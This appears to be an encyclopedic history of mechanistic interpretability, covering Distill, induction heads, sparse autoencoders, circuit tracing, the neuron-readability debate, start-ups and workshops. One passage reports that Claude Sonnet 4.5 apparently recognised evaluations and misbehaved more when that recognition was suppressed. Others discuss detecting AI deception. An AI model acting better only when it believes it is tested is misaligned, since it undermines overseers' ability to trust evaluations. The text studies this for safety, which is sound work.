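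Distill's editors had conflicting roles. An editor who had mentored an author then had to accept or reject the article. Some editors helped so much that authors offered them co-authorship, but accepting would have compromised their independence. Articles by editors attracted suspicion, so the team held back several it considered valuable. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews slowed. The editors also worried that a weakened Distill would discourage others from starting something better. They considered handing the journal over but preferred to preserve it as it was.

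*ML Research links*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, connected the break with the recent founding of Anthropic by people who had worked on Distill. The new company may have taken up some of their time. But the editors thanked people who had helped them with the decision "over the last few years", so their difficulties began before Anthropic was founded. Distill's two newest articles, both about neural networks for graphs, appeared after the notice because the editors finished the reviews already under way.

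### What Distill left behind

The editors said the journal did not change how most institutions treat interactive work. Its effect on interpretability was larger, but Olah's group wrote most of the important articles and could have published them on its own website. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic program for understanding the inside of neural networks, though he acknowledges that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influences his view. He is praising the research program, which might have existed without the journal.

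Distill's clearest contribution was a place to publish that did not depend on one employer. Olah moved from Google to OpenAI while Distill was running, and readers could follow the work from "Feature Visualization" to the Circuits thread in the same journal. Distill also published the reviews of its peer-reviewed articles. The Circuits thread gave later researchers a shared vocabulary of features, circuits and superposition, and worked examples they could check.

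The editors released the article template as open-source software and recommended that most authors self-publish. They suggested VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI, as another outlet. Olah's group later published its Transformer Circuits Thread without a journal's editors or reviewers.

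## Interpretability teams at AI companies and start-ups

Chris Olah left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Most of his co-authors from Distill's Circuits thread did not join him immediately. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh stayed at OpenAI, and Shan Carter joined Anthropic later. On 22 December 2021 Olah's new team published "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the first paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Unlike the Distill articles, it was about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models.

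The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers on why they did interpretability work. They compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and hoped it might reveal the safety problems of future models.

### When each team began

| Team | First public work on mechanisms | Leader |
|---|---|---|
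| OpenAI | "Zoom In", March 2020 | Chris Olah, until he left |
| Anthropic | "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", December 2021 | Chris Olah |
| Google DeepMind | Tracr, a tool that turns readable programs into transformer weights, January 2023 | Neel Nanda, since 2023 |

Of these teams, DeepMind's has the least clear starting date. In 2021 Thomas McGrath, Been Kim and others published a study that used probes to find which chess concepts DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned, but they did not try to recover an algorithm. Nanda, the second author of Anthropic's first Transformer Circuits paper, joined DeepMind in 2023, and his Effective Altruism Forum profile describes him as leader of its mechanistic interpretability team. McGrath later co-founded the start-up Goodfire.

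OpenAI rebuilt its team after Olah left. In 2023 Cammarata started a project there that used GPT-4 to explain neurons, and that July OpenAI set up a larger group, Superalignment, to study how to control very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Jeff Wu, who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, under Anthropic.

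The companies don't regularly publish the size of these teams. Author lists are a rough substitute, although they include people who helped only briefly and leave out team members who worked on other projects. "Zoom In" had six authors, and Anthropic's main paper on circuit tracing in March 2025 had 27.

### Induction heads, 2022

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and each consists of several units called heads. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately and contain the network's neurons. In its first paper, Anthropic studied models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, which are small enough to analyze almost completely. The two-layer models contained induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

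Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later reaches "Ada" again. The mechanism has three steps:

1. In an early layer, a head adds to each word's activations some information about the word before it, so the position of "Quill" now records that it follows "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a position that follows "Ada" and finds "Quill".
3. The head copies "Quill" forward, which makes it a more likely next word.

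This works for a name the model has never seen, because it depends only on the match.

Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage, Nanda and colleagues then asked how much of a model's ability to learn from earlier text depends on these heads. In "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), they measured that ability as

$$\text{score}=L_{500}-L_{50}$$

where $L_k$ is the model's average loss on the $k$th token of a text. A token is a word or part of a word, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from a longer context.

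"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models at many points during training. In models with more than one layer, the score for in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at about the time the induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, did not show this jump. Switching the heads off in small models without MLP layers removed much of the ability to learn in context. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so something else that develops at the same stage could explain the improvement.

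Outsiders could check this result fairly easily. A university group can train a two-layer model, and in 2023 the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training.

### Sparse autoencoders, 2022–2024

The MLP layers were harder because many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. In 2022 Anthropic's team built very small networks to study superposition, which Olah and colleagues had proposed as an explanation in "Zoom In". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. One combination of activations means "dog" and another means "apple". If "dog" and "heart" occur together, their sum may look like "apple", but this does little harm if the two concepts rarely occur together.

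If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. Mint's *Researchers are figuring out how large language models work* reports that Anthropic tried several workarounds and got good results on very small language models in 2023 with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations $x$, it computes

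$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

where $f$ holds the strength of each feature, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $W_e$ and $W_d$ are weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ makes the features sparser and the reconstruction worse.

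In "Towards Monosemanticity" (October 2023), Anthropic's researchers applied this method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons and analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Some features responded to DNA sequences or Arabic script. A person also scored features and neurons from 0 to 14 for how easy they were to interpret. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could form no hypothesis about the neuron. The test measured only whether features look meaningful to a reader, and a one-layer model can do very little. But Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, mostly outside the large companies, published similar results on Pythia models at about the same time. Cunningham later moved to Anthropic.

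In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was selling to customers. The researchers trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on one middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Zvi wrote in the blog post *i am the golden gate bridge* that the team again found single neurons harder to interpret than features.

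One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is causal evidence for the feature's label, because changing the feature changed the output as the label predicted. The dictionary was clearly incomplete. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Roughly two-thirds of the dictionary's 34 million features never became active.

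Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment, because the company keeps Claude's weights private. The public could only chat with the altered model, which Anthropic put online for a day. In June 2024, OpenAI released a dictionary viewer for GPT-4. Willison (2024) noted that it showed only 65,536 of the full dictionary's 16 million features and displayed them on a public text collection instead of OpenAI's training data. One feature seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions and passing information to the Admiralty. DeepMind did more for outside researchers that summer by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for open models that anyone can download.

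### Circuit tracing, 2025

A dictionary lists the features a network can represent but doesn't show how the network produces an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the MLP layers using sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later one. They replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder, ran a prompt, and graphed which features had raised or lowered the activation of others. Then they removed the minor connections and tested the simplified graph by changing features in the original model.

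The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas lay between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had computed the state as an intermediate step. On other prompts, the model selected a rhyming word before generating the line that led up to that word.

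The researchers also found that with the transcoder in place, the model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of cases. The graphs gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and did not show how attention heads determine which tokens to attend to. In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making the same kind of graph for small open models, so outsiders could use the method but could not check what Anthropic had reported about Haiku.

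### Weak results on practical tasks

By 2024, some researchers doubted that sparse autoencoders captured enough of a model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers hid this by reporting the loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. Bushnaq pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes much more computing power when the loss is already low. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed. Nanda replied that it is difficult to convert loss into computing power correctly and that nobody knew how to judge the quality of the dictionary of features an autoencoder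 learns.

The survey by Barez and colleagues also covers faults in the features themselves, including features that never activate, duplicates, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can score well on some of the usual aggregate measures, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

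DeepMind's team tested autoencoders on a task that a company might need, detecting users with harmful intentions. In March 2025 Nanda and his colleagues reported that a simple linear probe on the raw activations detected them almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts missing from its training data. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to make autoencoders a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the mood of 2024 and 2025 as confused and miserable. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague, and one labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

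### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In December 2025 DeepMind's team set out a new direction it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and his colleagues had come to doubt that anyone would fully reverse-engineer a large model soon. They proposed starting from a safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's output, prompting it or training a probe. Researchers would turn to something like a sparse autoencoder only if those methods were not enough.

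Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, described internal representations that became active when the model seemed to recognize a test. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good behavior in tests had depended on recognizing that it was being tested. This was useful to know before release, and learning it did not require a complete account of the network. Anthropic continued the practice with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Astral Codex Ten's list of techniques follows another writer's breakdown of the concepts in that model's system card.

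Supporters of a more ambitious program think that partial methods will fail when they matter most. In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Amodei wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of AI deception because researchers cannot "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Behavior alone cannot show whether a model is deceptive, since a model that deceives well behaves like an honest one. Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he urged other companies to assign more people to it.

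A pragmatic researcher could accept all of that and still disagree about the method. The main weakness of the pragmatic approach is its reliance on substitute tasks. For example, researchers have to test a lie detector on lies they arranged, and real deception by a more capable model might look different inside. A full account of the mechanism would not depend on having the right examples, but it is unclear when one would be finished, and companies will keep releasing models in the meantime.

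Gao defended the ambitious goal in a reply to DeepMind's team. His group at OpenAI had trained small models in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections and researchers can trace whole circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. Others tried to break down the weights of ordinary networks. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Lee Sharkey explained why he thought lists of features were inadequate. In some networks, the days of the week lie in a plane and a simple rotation turns each day into the next, but a dictionary that treats them as seven separate features does not capture that rotation.

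In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on a "global workspace" in its models. The term comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a few items at a time become available to many separate mental processes. Researchers have also compared a model's internal activity with what it writes. In an experiment described in Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time, and monitored its layers. The model wrote just the five numbers, so any introspection would have been visible only in its activations.

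### Start-ups and nonprofits

| Organization | Started | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | July 2020 as an online group, a nonprofit institute from 2023 | Donations and company sponsors |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Began with philanthropic grants |
| Goodfire | 2024 | $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025, $150 million in February 2026 |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Donations |

EleutherAI began as a volunteer effort to build open language models, and it has contributed to interpretability mostly by giving outsiders models to study. Apollo Research, in London, combined interpretability with tests for deceptive behavior. Six of its staff helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025), including Sharkey, the first author, who later moved to Goodfire. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann founded Transluce as an independent laboratory to publish tools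 for examining AI systems.

Goodfire is the main commercial bet on interpretability. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that the company raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, with Menlo Ventures leading the round and Anthropic also investing. Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect a model's internals and adjust its behavior. One early partner, the Arc Institute, used Goodfire's tools to look for biological concepts in a model trained on DNA. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives the company's valuation in February 2026 as $1.25 billion, which reflects what investors expect to earn and is not evidence that the methods work.

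### Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that challenged the basic reason for using sparse autoencoders. He argues that networks seldom pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that he and others misread the evidence for superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

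Cammarata began with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in the image classifier that he and Olah had studied. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which pointed faces and cars seen at an angle share. It also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

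Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, a car feature that "Zoom In" described as spread over dog neurons. He writes that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing the car there. He never saw another example and knows of no other published circuit of that kind. When he retrained the classifier with modern design changes but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

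Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it learns. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to "pr" and also to some encoded web addresses and Bengali text. The addresses contained words with "pr" once decoded, as did the Bengali once Cammarata translated it.

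Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

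Many reports compare the 90% figure with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret, but the two figures come from different models and tests. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's response to every token in a text. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions closely matched its actual responses. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison, on GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023. Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the change of test matters more, because a neuron can have one main meaning and still be hard to predict.

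Hindsight is also a danger when interpreting neurons. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, ceramic tiles and cigarette-wrapping machines, which seem unrelated until someone notices that they are all made in Italy. An ingenious person could find something that the items in many random lists have in common. Predicting what the neuron will do next guards against this.

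Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a second open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and published them on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors, including Cammarata, were at Goodfire. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used it to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. A harder test was to write new text from the description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions did more than summarize examples already seen.

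Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the model's "experts", the subnetworks of which it uses only a few for each token, and found that the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. Even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation of one token in a large model might have to mention hundreds of thousands of them. The post also reports that the model Goodfire tested needs about 12% of its neurons, not 7.8%, when inneratom-ai includes a subnetwork that Goodfire left untouched and ranks all the neurons together.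 This is the anonymous group's first post on the forum LessWrong, and its planned test of the 90% claim is still to come.

Nanda's objection would apply even if every label were right. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. He called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part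 of knowing how the network uses it.

Other researchers had found similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Transluce's two founders, reported months before the essay that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers connected with Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

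The practical results are more modest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Autoencoder features had similarly performed worse than simple probes in DeepMind's test. But neurons roughly matched trained methods at steering a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find behaviors hidden in altered models.

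### What companies provide and what they control

The results above needed resources that few universities have. Anthropic's researchers could work on Claude because their employer owned it, and training a dictionary of 34 million features takes a lot of computing power. Companies can also pay salaries that universities can't match. Goodfire raised about as much in April 2025 as DARPA budgeted for the first three fiscal years of its Explainable AI program.

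The money also ties the research to a few employers. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment within a year, and when one DeepMind team changed direction, so did a large part of the field's experienced staff. The organizations are also not all independent of each other. Anthropic, which employs one of the largest teams and publishes its papers, owns a share of Goodfire. Goodfire has a product to sell, but Cammarata's essay is not simple advertising, since it conflicts with an earlier claim by the company's chief executive, Eric Ho. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho presented sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough in resolving superposition, a problem that Cammarata now thinks was mostly a mistake.

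Much of this work appears without peer review. In one of its informal updates, Anthropic's team asked readers of the Transformer Circuits Thread to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". In an overview of methods, Barez and colleagues use different colors for formally published work and work without peer review. Findings risk being publicized before the evidence is available. An OpenAI employee called Cammarata's essay "a major moment in scientific history" almost four weeks before the technical paper appeared.

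Self-publication is also fast, and open models let outsiders respond quickly. The anonymous test on 23 models appeared 44 days after the essay. Cammarata says his results extend to models with trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3. Outsiders with enough computing power can examine Kimi K3, but testingthewaters points out that nobody outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can tell whether the techniques work on the private models those companies sell.

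## Workshops, training programs and groups for mechanistic interpretability

From 2021 to the middle of 2023, people outside the AI companies who wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability mostly met online. The first public workshop on the subject at a major conference took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024. More than 600 people attended the second, a little over 16 months later.

### Forums, guides and MATS

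According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come to believe that language models could threaten humanity's survival, and they hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. They posted their findings on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, and talked in chat groups on Discord and Slack.

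Neel Nanda wrote some of the material that newcomers started with. In 2022 he published a popular guide to the field, and with Joseph Bloom he released TransformerLens, free software for recording and changing the activations inside a language model. In the guide he avoided a strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, writing that it "feels distinct" from other interpretability research because of its culture and research taste. The organizers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in Vienna, who included Nanda, later credited much of the field's growth to easy-to-use software, coding tutorials for beginners and introductions like his.

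Many of these introductions began their account of work on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could read one without learning that older research on NLP interpretability existed.

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative has supported it. MATS began in 2021, before any of the workshops, but it covers AI safety in general, not only mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for people from outside machine learning.

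In 2023 there was also an invitation-only workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The speakers included researchers who had worked on NLP interpretability for years, so the two communities had some contact before they shared any public meetings.

People can still enter the field informally. For *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026), teams had the weekend of 5–7 June to complete a small research project. Participants could find teammates on a chat server, and teams submitted their work to itch.io, a site known mainly for independent video games.

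### Why little of the early work reached journals or arXiv

Before mid-2023 these researchers rarely posted their findings even on arXiv, which has no peer review, so slow or hostile reviewers cannot fully explain why they published so little. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, because a better understanding of networks might help others build dangerous ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2023 post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan for this argument. Others wanted more contact with academics, and Chan helped organize the public workshops of 2024 and 2025.

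Researchers probably also had more ordinary reasons for posting on forums. Their intended readers were already there and could respond within hours, and people who were not pursuing academic careers had less use for a formal publication. The most admired work in the field, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, also appeared on a website.

Forum posts could have a lasting effect on research. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, described the "logit lens", which turns the activations at a middle layer directly into a prediction of the next word. It shows how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. The method became widely used, and academics later published papers that built on it. Critics have since argued that it gives a very incomplete account of what causes the model's output.

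But people who did not read the forums had trouble finding the work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field's literature, found that research databases omit much of it because they exclude blogs and forums. Many language researchers did not know that the new community existed, and some members of that community may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Forum posts also had no formal reviewers, who might have pointed out earlier work on the same technique.

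### The dispute with NLP interpretability

Olah's approach was new for image classifiers, which most researchers explained with saliency maps. Computer vision was also more central to machine learning than language processing was. Saphra found that ICML papers in 2020 referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, more than three times as often as to any ACL conference.

When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying the models' neurons, attention heads and internal representations. Disagreement over this earlier work became public once mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences. On social media in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion called a new paper on controlling language models important but complained that it ignored about five years of research on the subject. Jacob Andreas joked that it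 was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the paper missed direct precedents and better baselines.

Activation patching is one of the disputed methods. Suppose a model completes "The currency of Japan is the" with "yen" and the same sentence about Mexico with "peso". A researcher saves the activations from the first run, then replaces one component's activations with the saved ones during the second run. If the answer changes to "yen", that component was carrying information about the country. If it does not change, the information may be elsewhere, or another component may carry it too. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues applied this technique to neural networks in 2020. In his guide two years later, Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper.

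Crediting the wrong people mostly harms those who lose the credit, but with probing it could also lead newcomers to repeat old mistakes, such as leaving out a proper baseline. Some language researchers had already begun changing the representations that probes found, to check whether the model used them. In 2024, other researchers argued that features from sparse autoencoders needed the same kind of check. Language researchers had been using sparse representations since at least 2018, although Anthropic's 2023 results brought these representations far more attention.

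The complaints of rediscovery were fair about methods, but some of the new work was original. Earlier studies of attention had mostly described what single heads do, while the work on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that this work excited the older community. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers also replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of a model's behavior. This reply is less convincing, because linguists had been intervening on internal components too.

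The other defense is that the newcomers brought people, energy and money to interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both came from language research, accept this and credit the new community with the field's popularity. Alexander Rush of Cornell Tech observed in 2024 that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Many language researchers began to use the term for their own work, partly to signal that they were following the newer debate. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list grants and students looking for advisers among the incentives.

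In 2023, the organizers of BlackboxNLP tried to bring the two sides together by inviting mechanistic interpretability researchers to join a panel, where they discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that his community had tried to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at the specialized meetings for language interpretability. Belinkov had already invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to those meetings. He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest workshop in language processing for several years and that the main conferences all had an interpretability track. The ACL's policy on preprints had discouraged researchers who were used to posting their results immediately, but the ACL has since relaxed it.

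### The workshops, 2024–2026

| Date | Meeting | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2024 | First Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | ICML, Vienna |
| From 2024 | New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) series | Regional workshops |
| June 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision | CVPR |
| 7 December 2025 | Second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | NeurIPS, San Diego |
| June 2026 | How Do Vision Models Work? | CVPR |
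| 11 July 2026 | Third Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | ICML, Seoul |

In Vienna, the seven organizers accepted 93 papers, at most about two-thirds of the "140+" submissions reported on the next edition's website (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, held at the same conference eight years earlier, had 24 papers. Attendees in Vienna had to register for the conference's workshops but did not need research experience.

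The organizers wrote that researchers in industry and academia were working in "relatively disparate circles", each with slightly different notation and terminology. For example, they listed interchange interventions, causal tracing and path patching among the variants of activation patching. They traced these methods back to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues, which Nanda's guide did not credit. Atticus Geiger, whose group had also used the technique in 2020, was one of the organizers.

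The organizers were also open to criticism of the field, inviting negative results and asking for cases in which mechanistic interpretability could beat simpler methods in a "fair fight". DeepMind made such a comparison the following March and found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. The third prize in Vienna, worth $250, went to "Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs". "Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects", which received an honorable mention, examined problems with explaining a network by asking what would have happened if one part had been different.

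The series did not return to ICML in 2025, but *What's on the programme at ICML2025* (Smith, 2025) lists a tutorial on mechanistic interpretability for language models. ICML also held a separate interpretability workshop on 19 July, where Been Kim and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce gave talks.

The second workshop was held on Sunday, 7 December 2025. In late August the organizers had announced 6 December, but nine days later they wrote that NeurIPS had moved the event (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025), and the conference program confirms the later date. Five of the seven Vienna organizers were on the new committee, together with the London director of MATS. Chris Olah, Kim and Schwettmann gave the keynotes. Kim had helped found the 2016 workshop on human interpretability, one of the first organized meetings on interpretability.

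The figure of "over 600" attendees in San Diego comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's abstract proposing the third workshop. Organizers seeking another slot have a reason to emphasize high attendance, but this is the best figure available. It cannot be compared with the 93 papers in Vienna, since people can attend without submitting anything.

The workshop had to compete for a place at ICML 2026, which received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. The workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette (2026), explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they decided case by case whether to bring back an existing group or let a new one take on the same topic. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned their program around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

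When the call for papers came out in April, the organizers knew only that the workshop would be on 10 or 11 July. BIFOLD (2026), a research institute in Berlin, gives 11 July as the date of its researchers' contribution. The organizers do not appear to have published submission or attendance figures for Seoul, so it is unclear whether the workshop was still growing.

### Mechanistic interpretability returns to vision

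By 2024 most mechanistic interpretability research had moved to language models. A team of computer vision researchers therefore proposed a workshop for CVPR and posted the proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to fund. They knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference. They thought language research had attracted more people because companies usually address safety while building language models. They said that an existing series on explainable AI for computer vision, unlike their workshop, did not focus on the computation inside a model.

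Under the MIV workshop's *Call for Papers* (2025), authors could either submit an original paper of up to four pages, which CVPR would publish in its workshop proceedings, or present work without formal publication. The papers in CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) include one on generating medical images and another on a model that links pictures with text.

The workshop returned in 2026 as CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work*. The organizers describe it as a follow-up with a broader subject, the scientific study of how vision models learn, represent and reason. The term "mechanistic interpretability" was in the workshop's title for only one year.

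### Signs of convergence

The main workshop also broadened its scope. In Vienna, the organizers had defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering the algorithms in a neural network. In its call for San Diego, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them." This definition includes probing and most of what language researchers had been doing since 2016. It is close to the broad technical sense of the term that Saphra and Wiegreffe had described a year earlier.

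Individual researchers had also crossed over. Saphra was on the panel in Vienna with Geiger, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Wiegreffe helped organize the San Diego workshop. Sebastian Lapuschkin, who had led the 2019 Clever Hans study in the explainable AI tradition, co-wrote the BIFOLD paper in Seoul on predicting and steering the behavior of reasoning models.

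Ideas from mechanistic interpretability also reached the natural language processing community. The 28 full papers accepted at the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop included a new benchmark for sparse autoencoders (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, in *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*). Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that the dispute led to a productive dialogue, but their judgment is not fully independent because they rely partly on Saphra and Wiegreffe for this history.

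The BlackboxNLP and mechanistic interpretability communities have not merged. BlackboxNLP met in Suzhou in November 2025, and the mechanistic interpretability workshop met at NeurIPS in San Diego the following month, each with its own organizers and reviewers. CogInterp, another NeurIPS workshop held in San Diego on the same day as the mechanistic interpretability workshop, brought together cognitive scientists and AI researchers to study a level of explanation between a model's behavior and its mechanisms. Its organizers also complained that fields were separated, in their case AI and cognitive science.

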